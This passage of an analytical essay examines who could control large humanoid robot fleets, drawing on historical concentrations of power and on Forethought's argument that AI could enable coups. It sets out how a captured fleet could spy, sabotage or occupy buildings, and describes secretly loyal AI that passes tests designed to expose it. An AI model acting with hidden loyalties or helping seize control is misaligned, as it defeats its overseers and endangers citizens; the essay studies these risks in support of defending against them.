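Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing any one maker. In the first case no single theft yields half of the country's robots, so the main danger of losing that many is an order from Beijing. In the second, the theft of one key is enough, and the chance of that is 1% a year. A ban that led to the second market would make such a loss less likely only if the yearly chance of an order from Beijing were above 1%, and nobody knows that chance. An order from Beijing would probably do more harm than a theft,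 because it would be most likely to come during a war, when America most needed its hospitals and ports, while a criminal might strike in any ordinary week and ask for money.

The third case is much less concentrated than the second. The largest maker has 20,000 robots instead of 60,000, and Washington can reach 60,000 instead of all 100,000, but each of four allied governments could reach 10,000 through its own maker. The third case also removes most of Beijing's reach, provided the allied makers do not hand their software to Chinese suppliers. The exemptions for Husqvarna, ANSCER and the Korean company T-Robotics are a step toward the third case, but the Pentagon must approve each company separately, and each maker has to plan for production in America. If Congress wants the third case, it could exempt allied makers as a group and check who controls their updates.

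There may also be more American makers than assumed in the table. If the protected market attracted ten equal companies, the index would fall to 1,000, and no maker would have more than 10,000 robots. But humanoids are expensive to develop, and they improve with data from robots already at work, so a company that gets ahead may well stay ahead.

### Supplier diversity as a rule

A government that wants to prevent any one party from controlling too many robots could limit concentration directly, for example by requiring that no more than a third of the humanoids in the country's hospitals accept updates under the same signing key, take orders from the same fleet server or run the same robot control model. It could count robots by key, server and model rather than by brand. If all three American makers in the second case used one company's model, the index by model would be 10,000.

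The limit would work better across a whole health service than inside each hospital. A hospital with 200 robots from three makers would have to stock three sets of spare parts, provide three kinds of training and keep three systems patched. Most of that cost would disappear if each hospital could choose one make and the health service tracked the totals.

A country could let a maker that reached the limit keep selling if the maker divided its fleet into parts with separate keys, servers and staff. This would protect well against a stolen key, but it would give no protection against a chief executive or government with authority over all the parts. The country therefore needs a second limit, on the share of robots whose makers answer to the same foreign government.

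Countries without a humanoid industry face a harder choice, because nearly every robot they buy will come from a company that some other government can pressure. If such a country buys half its robots from China and half from the United States, a takeover of all of them becomes very unlikely, since the two rivals would have little reason to act together. But two governments, instead of one, could then take over half. That risk may be acceptable for robots that carry linen, but for the few jobs where losing half the robots would be a disaster, it would be safer to run them on local servers and require local approval before anyone abroad can install an update.

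## Earlier concentrations of industrial and military power

Nobody has yet commanded a large fleet of humanoids against other people's wishes, so the best evidence on how someone might gain or lose such power comes from older kinds of force. A trading company, a wartime government, the first nuclear power and a mercenary chief each held an unusually large share of military or industrial power. All four depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, though some had far more chance to refuse than others.

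### A company with a larger army than Britain's

The East India Company, a London trading firm founded in 1600, governed two thirds of the Indian subcontinent by the mid-1850s. Its armies began as a handful of guards at its trading posts and started to grow in the 1740s, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. In 1765, after defeating the Mughal emperor, the Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, and could use them to pay for more soldiers.

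The Company's three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, grew from a combined total of about 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*. That is a doubling roughly every 14 years. By 1805 the force was larger than the British Army, according to *The Company's Sword* (Welsch, 2022). The museum puts it at 250,000 "by the early 19th century", which is probably a few decades too early, since a textbook from NIOS, India's national open school, gives about 200,000 for 1824 and 250,000 for 1844.

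The East India Company's directors were months away by ship, and their officers in India repeatedly defied them. European officers made up only 1 or 2% of the force, but the Company needed them to command the rest. In 1776 officers in Madras helped overthrow the governor. In 1796 a mutiny made the directors and the British government abandon a plan to reorganise the armies. In 1809 more than 90% of the European officers in the south mutinied against another governor, George Barlow, who appealed directly to the Indian soldiers. Welsch recounts that the Company later recalled Barlow, and the officers ended up with more influence than before.

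The British state had legal power over the Company throughout this time. A government Board of Control had supervised the Company since 1784, and from 1833 the Company governed India only as a trustee for the Crown, according to an 1856 gazetteer reproduced by The Victorian Web. Although Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes the Company as greatly diminished by 1853, it still appointed its own officers. Parliament could have taken over the Company's army in any of those years, but had little reason to while the arrangement was profitable.

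In 1857 Indian regiments of the East India Company's Bengal Army rebelled, and local rulers and thousands of other people joined them. The Bengal Army had recruited heavily among high-caste Hindus from one region, so its men felt strong ties to each other. For the Company, this was like a flaw shared by a fleet of robots, because a grievance that led one regiment to rebel could lead others to do the same. The Madras and Bombay armies recruited elsewhere and mostly stayed loyal, which helped the British win.

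Parliament ended the Company's rule before the fighting was over, 93 years after the Company was granted Bengal's taxes. *An Act for the better Government of India*, dated 2 August 1858, transferred to the Queen's government the territories that the Company had held in trust for her. The Crown then recruited more Punjabi Muslims, Sikhs and Gurkhas, and moved the Company's European gunners into the Royal Artillery. It had learned to draw on several sources of soldiers, for much the same reason that a hospital system might buy robots from several makers. However, humanoid robots have no grievances, so a company with a robot army would not face the kind of mutiny that ended the Company's rule.

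### Bombers from a car company

During the Second World War, the American government directed most of the country's heavy industry. In early 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car companies switched to making tanks, engines and aircraft. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), American tank production grew by a factor of 2.57 a year before the war effort and 4.47 a year once it began. For fighter planes, the factor rose from 1.25 to 2.8.

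Ford built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine heavy bomber, much more slowly at first. Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, promised to build one an hour. He wrote that comparing a Ford car with the bomber was "like matching a garage with a skyscraper". On 3 March 1941, Ford won a $480 million contract for 800 complete planes and 1,200 kits for other companies to assemble, according to Business Insider.

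Ford built a new plant for the bombers rather than converting a car factory. It broke ground in April 1941 on farmland at Willow Run, near Detroit, and the plant was to cover 3.5 million square feet, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford adapted its car production methods to the bomber. Sorensen's team divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 smaller ones, then worked out the order in which to join them.

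An assembly line works best when the design stays the same, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change required expensive new work on the line. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited Ford's Willow Run plant in April 1942 and again in February 1943. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum in Michigan, Ford's managers explained the trouble with design changes, and Truman told them he wanted finished bombers.

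Ford eventually came very close to keeping Sorensen's promise. The Henry Ford's *Building the B-24 Center Wing in Record Time, Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives a peak average of one bomber every 63 minutes, which the plant reached in 1944, three years after the contract. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* counts 8,685 bombers between May 1942 and June 1945, including 1,893 kits. Building them all took 37 months, compared with the 19 it would have taken at the peak rate, working 16 hours a day.

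Ford could have refused to build bombers at Willow Run. In 1940 Henry Ford had turned down an order for aircraft engines because most of them were for Britain, which was at war, and the government gave the order to another carmaker, Packard. The government's power over industry lasted only as long as the war did, and Willow Run finished its last Liberator bomber in June 1945. Ford also could not ground a bomber or change its course after delivery, whereas a humanoid's maker can change the robot's software for as long as the update channel works.

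A factory that makes warehouse humanoids might not need converting in a war. With new software, a robot that carries bins could be carrying ammunition within days. Adding weapons and protection against mud and shrapnel would take longer, since those are hardware.

Turning a car plant into a humanoid plant would probably be quicker than Willow Run was. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a Western car plant would take 6 to 10 months, and note that Ford recently switched a Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that a plant can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, based on a discounted version of Agility's target. A building the size of Willow Run would then produce about 315,000 a year, roughly twenty times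 what the whole industry made in 2025.

### Four years alone with the bomb

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could explode a nuclear weapon. The historian Michael Gordin, in a talk on his history of the period (Gordin, 2010), points out that no other country has ever been in that position. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, how many soldiers American planners should send home and how hard they should bargain depended on how long the monopoly would last.

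The American monopoly on atomic weapons gave Washington much less leverage than it had hoped. According to a review in American Scientist, President Truman felt strengthened by news of the first test during the Potsdam conference in July 1945, but he only hinted at the weapon to Stalin. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies. Over the next four years he tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin.

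One reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs. It had 13 in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and none was kept ready for use. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe before such a force stopped it.

The bomb was also too destructive to be a credible threat in most disputes. Truman could threaten to destroy Moscow, but the threat was hard to believe in a dispute over road access to Berlin. The bombers he sent to Britain during the blockade had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal saved West Berlin, though the bomb may have helped by deterring Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes.

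A fleet of humanoids would be easier to use for coercion than bombs, because its owner could deploy only a small part of it. Fifty robots, for example, can block a gate without killing anybody. A few robots that can occupy a building may therefore give their owner more everyday leverage than a few bombs.

Truman limited who could use the atomic bomb while only the United States had it. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, he ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the weapons, and in July 1948 Truman refused the armed forces' request to take custody of them. In 1946 the United States also offered to give up its bombs under international control, but only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

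The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by testing its own bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Warren and Siracusa's *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* (2021), all Western military strategies against Soviet aggression had relied on that monopoly. The test came earlier than most American officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had suggested it would take 20 years, and in July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had given Soviet intelligence the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

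When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States lost its monopoly but still had about 170 bombs to the Soviet Union's one or two. A country with a lead in robots might likewise keep it for years after a rival built its first good robot.

### Two keys and a code

As the American nuclear stockpile grew into the thousands, a single rogue officer with a bomb became a serious danger. The armed forces adopted the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who only watches the door doesn't qualify.

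To launch Minuteman missiles, two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre normally has to send the same command before the missiles launch, so a conspiracy to launch them would need four people in two places.

The rule doesn't prevent someone from using a captured weapon. In 1960 members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs already mounted on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single young American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The lock, called a permissive action link, sits inside the weapon and prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. People elsewhere hold the code, so neither they nor the soldiers who have the bomb can use it alone. Later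 versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

Commanders disliked anything that might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the locks existed for years without dividing control, and nobody outside the Air Force could tell.

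Robot makers could copy the principle only in part. A lock that blocks everything by default causes little disruption on a nuclear weapon, which sits unused, but a warehouse robot has to move all day. The lock would have to cover only fleet-wide and other rare, dangerous commands. Someone would also have to check from time to time that the code was not easy to guess, such as eight zeros.

Neither safeguard restrains the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The officers check that the order is genuine, which would not stop an order the president really gave. A robot maker has the same gap if its chief executive can overrule the approvers.

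### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group was a Russian private army that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had grown rich on catering contracts, ran it. The Russian state paid for it, and President Vladimir Putin later said that it had received about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Its heavy weapons and ammunition came largely from the army, so the state could have left it without shells within weeks. But the fighters took their orders from Prigozhin and his commanders.

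On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's command. He refused. On the night of 23 June his men crossed from Ukraine into Russia, and by morning they held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was directing much of the war. A column drove north towards Moscow and by Prigozhin's account came within 200 kilometres of it. His men shot down several helicopters and a command plane. That evening, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, they turned back on Prigozhin's orders.

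Few of Wagner's fighters are known to have refused to join the mutiny, and few Russian soldiers on the ground tried to stop it. Putin told the newspaper *Kommersant* that he met Wagner's commanders five days later and offered to let them keep serving under another Wagner officer. He said many of them nodded, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and did not see them, answered that the men disagreed. If that account is accurate, the state might have been able to separate the commanders from Prigozhin, but it did not try until after the mutiny. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. The Kremlin denied killing him, and the state took over much of what he had run.

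Wagner had existed for about nine years, and its open break with the Russian government lasted one day. Withholding money takes time to have an effect, while an armed column can act on orders at once. A government that pays for a fleet of police robots but leaves the signing key and the fleet server with a private maker would be in Putin's position. It could cancel the next year's contract but couldn't stop a command the maker sent that afternoon. The ministry also gave Prigozhin three weeks' notice that he was about to lose his army. A government that wants to take back control of a fleet from an owner it distrusts should have the new keys working before it announces the change.

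### How a two-year lead becomes four to one

The Company's army took about 14 years to double. Robots that build other robots might multiply much faster, in which case a small head start would matter a great deal.

Suppose a producer's output doubles every T years, and a rival follows the same path L years behind. After t years, the leader's output is 2^(t/T) times its starting level, and the rival's is 2^((t−L)/T) times that same level. The leader therefore produces 2^(L/T) times as much as the rival. The table shows this ratio.

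| Time to double | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 2 years | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The first row is close to today's economies, in which a country two years behind the leader produces only 5% less. If output doubled every year, a country two years behind would produce a quarter as much as the leader.

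If two producers' robot fleets both double each year, the gap between them also doubles, but the ratio stays the same. A leader with 4,000 robots to a rival's 1,000 will have 8,000 to 2,000 a year later. The ratio increases only if the larger producer grows at a faster rate than the smaller one.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the economy could realistically double every year once AI can do people's work at a competitive cost, including controlling robots. In August 2026 he judged that current systems were not close to this. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the labour and nearly all output went into making more machines. Today a new factory is of little use without workers, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce.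 If factories could also make robots to do the work, reinvestment would bring much higher returns. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and runs around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder finds that output would double in about a year, or in well under two if construction delays are included. If the owners reinvested only half of their output, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would be slower at first, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. A two-year lead during those four years would give an advantage of only 1.4 to 1.

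### When the larger producer grows faster

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, examines the case in which the ratio does widen. If an economy can turn output into more labour, and more labour speeds up growth, then its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. The simplest version has a growth rate proportional to output, which gives

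Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed.

For example, if a country has an output of 60, its rival has 40, and k is set so that the first country initially grows at 5% a year, the rival initially grows at 3.3%. Their outputs are 120 and 60 after 10 years, 240 and 80 after 15, and 600 and 100 after 18. The first country's advantage has grown from 1.5 to 1 to 6 to 1 without fighting or stealing. The formula gives it infinite output in year 20, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point, and what matters is how far apart the two countries are by then.

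Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow all the others combined. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A leader that cut off trade would also lose access to parts it cannot make, but it might accept a short slump in exchange for lasting dominance.

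The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals can copy the leader's robots. They can buy one and take it apart, and the leader's companies would want to sell abroad. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort. The Soviet atomic bomb strongly supports the objection, because the United States guarded its bomb design more closely than any company guards a humanoid, and the Soviet Union still obtained it.

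Copying might take a long time to close the gap, though. If a rival starts at a quarter of the leader's size and doubles every 10 months by copying, while the leader doubles every 12, the rival gains a fifth of a doubling on the leader each year. It has to gain two doublings to catch up, which takes ten years.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before competitors match its AI. To exceed the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else, it would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. The author considers the outcome unlikely but possible, and later raised his estimate because very capable AI might speed up the doubling. A maker of humanoids using anything like present technology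 could not come close to doubling its stock every month.

### Gears, repairs and people at the mine

The nearest physical limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, gears that convert an electric motor's high speed and low force into enough force to lift a leg. In the basic design that Denain and Rivière use, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if all of them were used for that purpose.

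Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Both ranges are far above current production, but they assume that human engineers and workers do the building. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after a large number of capable robots are already at work.

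In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra gives better than even odds that this will be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his middle estimate is fifty years. He doubts that robot hands are good enough and thinks robots will break too often. Cotra replies that the robots' bodies may already be adequate and that the limitation is in controlling them.

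The breakdowns Lee mentions can greatly slow a fleet's growth. If each robot builds one new robot a year and none wear out, the fleet doubles in about 8 months. If robots last two years on average, half of the new ones only replace losses, and doubling takes nearly 17 months. If they last one year, the fleet never grows. A two-year lead gives the leader 7.4 times as many robots as its rival in the first case and 2.7 times as many in the second. The danger of a lead therefore depends on how long the robots last as well as how fast the factories run.

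He also argues that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of its staff, and that small jobs needing a person are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1% of the work that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Binder's partial answer is that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works for people who can move and retrain, but less well for an engineer with twenty years' experience of one machine.

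Lee's question about an economy without people is harder than the one that matters for control of a fleet. To get a four-to-one lead, a producer only needs robots that do enough of the work for output to double quickly, which could happen decades before robots replace the last miners. But as long as the producer depends on people, those people can stop work, and it is still somewhat like the East India Company, with a force that needs the cooperation of thousands who might withhold it.

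A leader in production could also lose its advantage if a rival gained control of the key that signs its robots' software updates. A rival with a quarter as many robots might take ten years to catch up by copying the leader, but by breaking into the leader's update channel it could control five times its original fleet the same day.

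## Robot soldiers and the risk of a coup

A ruler who wants to use an army against his own country needs soldiers who will obey him. If robots replaced enough of those soldiers, whoever controlled the robots might be able to overthrow a government with very little human help. Military humanoids are far from making this possible, but the armed forces of China and the United States are working on them.

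### Military humanoids on trial

On 3 December 2026 Chinese state television showed a humanoid in a helmet and body armour crawling forward and placing a dummy demolition charge, according to The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, built it. The robot also waved to four-legged "robot wolves" behind it to signal that they could advance. The broadcaster mentioned prototypes for combat engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical and nuclear hazards.

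It is unclear how much of this the robot did by itself. Elsewhere in the film, a humanoid copied the movements of a reporter in a motion-tracking suit. Norinco's spokesman said the robot could navigate and patrol autonomously, but La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified this. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, judged from the video that the robot still needed a person to steer it around obstacles, according to Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*. He is probably right, since he had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese weapon in a Chinese state newspaper.

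A year earlier the Chinese army had shown foreign cadets a suit-controlled robot that copied its operator's punches and blocks. Chip.pl's *Chiny zrobiły swojego Terminatora. Pierwszy taki żołnierz-robot zadaje arcyważne pytanie* (2025) describes it as closer to advanced remote control than to an autonomous soldier. This difference matters for the risk of a coup because each suit-controlled robot needs its own operator, so someone with 1,000 of them would still have to persuade 1,000 people to take part.

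Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents and found no evidence that any operational unit has an armed humanoid, according to The Indian Express' *From dance floor to war*. But researchers at the army's National University of Defense Technology have modelled an assault on a building by two teams with six robots between them, using equipment they expected to be available in five to ten years.

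The US Army received 103 proposals for its xTechHumanoid competition, and nine finalists demonstrated their technology in September 2026. Only one of the five winners, IHMC Robotics, presented a whole humanoid, an armoured robot named Alex that combines AI with human control. Of the other winners, two work on power supply, one makes touch sensors for fingertips, and one writes software that turns a commander's intentions into separate robot actions, according to LB.ua's *Армія США обрала пятьох переможців конкурсу з робототехніки xTechHumanoid* (2026). The awards suggest that the Army thinks humanoids are lacking in these areas.

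The Phantom, from the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, has had more publicity. Its first model, the MK1, can lift only 20 kilograms and is not waterproof, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*. The company says its successor, the MK2, lifts 91 kilograms and works in bad weather. Initial production should start in early 2027, according to РБК-Украина's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*.

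Foundation's account of its trials is doubtful. The company says it sent two MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026 for reconnaissance and supply work at the front. TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* reports that Craig Smith, a journalist who followed the delivery, says they got no further than the Polish border. Asked about this, Foundation's president, Mike LeBlanc, mentioned only a pilot demonstration at an unnamed place. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal records and experts also cast doubt on the company's claims about deployments and Pentagon contracts.

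Foundation has announced plans to build up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, according to Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ*. It also says it is discussing selling up to 1,000 to Israel, though IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* reports no agreed purchase. In October 2026 the company could not pay its staff, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many Phantoms will exist.

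### Batteries, breakdowns and hands

There seem to be no public independent tests of battery life for the Norinco robot or the Phantom. Unitree's H2 Plus lasts about three hours, but a race is a harsher test. At a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the winning humanoid took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, so each of its four batteries lasted about 40 minutes on average. Only six of the 21 robots that started the race finished.

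Humanoids have become much faster since then. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, some ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. But The Indian Express also describes stumbles and says humanoids remain unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Speed on a flat track is a poor measure of how a robot would cope with rubble or a crowd.

A humanoid has about 20 motors, and all of them have to work, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*. If each motor had a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, each day and about 45% over 30 days. Without repairs, an army could therefore lose nearly half its robots in a month to motor failures alone.

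The robots' hands may be their biggest weakness. TecnoAndroid reported that in a May 2026 demonstration, a person handed a Phantom a mortar round and the robot slowly lowered it. A soldier would also have to pick up the round, carry it over rough ground and do the same again under fire. In tests of hidden triggers by Zhou and colleagues, a robot arm bolted to a table completed only 29% of its tasks even when it hadn't been tampered with.

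### How many captured robots could act at once

Suppose someone captures 100,000 civilian humanoids in one country. Assume each robot has its own charger, runs for three hours on a full battery, takes two hours to recharge, and walks at one metre a second. Assume also that a tenth of them are broken at any time, roughly what a 2% daily failure rate and a five-day wait for repairs would produce.

If the attacker waits until all the batteries are full, 90,000 robots can act at once for three hours. After that they have to take turns charging. A robot working beside its charger is active for three hours in every five. One that guards a building two kilometres from its charger spends 67 minutes of each charge walking there and back, which leaves 113 minutes on guard.

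| Use of the robots | Robots in action at any moment |
| --- | --- |
| First three hours, all batteries full | 90,000 |
| Continuous work beside the chargers | 54,000 |
| Continuous guard 2 km from the chargers | 34,000 |
| Continuous guard 5 km from the chargers | 4,000 |

A captured fleet would be much more dangerous in the first few hours than a few days later. If the electricity company cut the power to the chargers, most of the robots would stop the same day. Spare batteries and generators would help the attacker, but someone would have to collect them beforehand.

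The robots would also be scattered. If they are distributed like the population and 3% of people live in the capital, about 2,700 working robots would be there. That is roughly the number of soldiers in four battalions, though the robots would have no weapons.

### Spying, sabotage and holding territory

Spying is the easiest use of a captured fleet. A robot can record a conversation while it charges, and its owner has no reason to notice. All 90,000 working robots could do this at once for months, and someone preparing a coup could use the recordings to learn where ministers sleep and which officers are unhappy.

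Sabotage takes more movement, but only for a few minutes. A robot could pull out a cable or block a lift, and thousands doing so together could disrupt a country's hospitals and warehouses for days. The attacker would probably get only one chance, because owners would then switch off the remaining robots.

Holding territory is much harder. The robots have to stay for days, replace those that run out of charge, and stop people who want to get past them. A few adults can push over a humanoid or throw a blanket over its cameras, so unarmed robots can hold a building only as long as people are too afraid to resist them.

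Drones would be better for some of this. Small attack drones like those both sides use in Ukraine cost around $500 each, so the $150,000 price of one Phantom would buy about 300. Drones are also faster and can't be pushed over. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that wheeled, tracked and four-legged robots would also generally be cheaper than humanoids for simple reconnaissance and supply missions.

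Drones would be more useful than humanoids for killing or frightening a plotter's opponents, but humanoids would be more useful for taking over the places where those opponents work. A drone cannot arrest a minister, search an office or operate the equipment in a television studio. A government that loses several officials to drones can appoint new ones, whereas a plotter who holds the cabinet and the main broadcaster can claim to be the government. Kateryna Bondar, of the American research institute CSIS, notes that stairwells, ladders and narrow corridors are built for people, which could favour humanoids. Civilian humanoids might also already be inside these buildings, with passes to locked rooms.

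### The argument premise by premise

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of fully replacing soldiers. They say this is far beyond today's systems but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

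The argument starts from the premise that rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. This premise is the best supported part of the argument, although people often obey orders they dislike.

They then argue that robots could replace these people, which is the premise least supported by what today's robots can do. An army that falls behind a rival with better robots will feel pressure to catch up, and in a crisis it may buy robots hastily and test them poorly. Cost could also favor replacing people. They cite an estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 with mass production.

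The next premise is that robots could be openly loyal to one person, because a head of state who already commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask for robots that obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots follow it.

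Robots could also be secretly loyal, meaning that they appear to serve the army while working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that made their AI. A hidden trigger is a primitive version of this, whereas a secretly loyal robot would work out for itself how to help that person and would try to pass any test that might expose it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a chief executive could tell one generation to make the next one loyal to him. The army's robots could then inherit that loyalty years later without any engineer knowing.

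Forethought concedes that this would be very hard to do today, because current models' deception is basic and easy to discover. One experiment suggests that detection depends on access to the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. An army that buys a closed model from a supplier would also be limited to exchanging messages with it.

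The final premise is that plotters need only part of an army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A government might therefore face this danger long before robots made up most of its forces.

### Why soldiers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how a few battalions can be enough to carry out a coup. He studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in coups in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters can therefore succeed by seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won.

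Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at +1 and joining a failed one at −3, since he may be shot. He values opposing a successful coup at −2 and opposing a failed one at 0. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and opposing is worth −2p. He does better by joining when 4p − 3 > −2p, or when p is above 50%. If every officer reasons the same way and a broadcast raises their estimate of p from 40% to 60%, the whole army changes sides without a battle.

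On Singh's account, a small robot force is more dangerous than its size alone would make it. Robots that obey one person will act regardless of what those around them do, so a plotter can count on them from the start. If 2,000 of them surround the ministries at dawn, human officers may decide that the coup is going to succeed and join it, in which case the robots would not have to defeat the army.

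AI could also influence officers' expectations directly. Forethought imagines a scenario in which most of an army's officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell those officers that the coup has broad support. But officers would lower their estimate of p if they believed that somebody could switch the robots off.

### Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent several thousand soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. The state television news showed this, so officers across the country could see that the plotters had not yet won.

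Some tank crews switched to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm his headquarters early on 21 August, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to attack, and several generals held back. Later that day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

Obedient robots could have replaced the Alpha unit, but the plotters themselves would still have hesitated. The defence minister, one of the coup's eight leaders, gave up when he could have ordered more violence. The failed Moscow coup is therefore good evidence that soldiers can stop an attack by refusing to take part, but weaker evidence that the coup would have succeeded if they had obeyed.

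The refusals in Seoul probably mattered more. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Officers who controlled the city's airspace did not know the purpose of the special forces' helicopters and delayed them for about 40 minutes. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building, and their aides blocked the doors with furniture.

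General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not comply. Yoon denied giving the order, but the Constitutional Court accepted the general's account. Shortly after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

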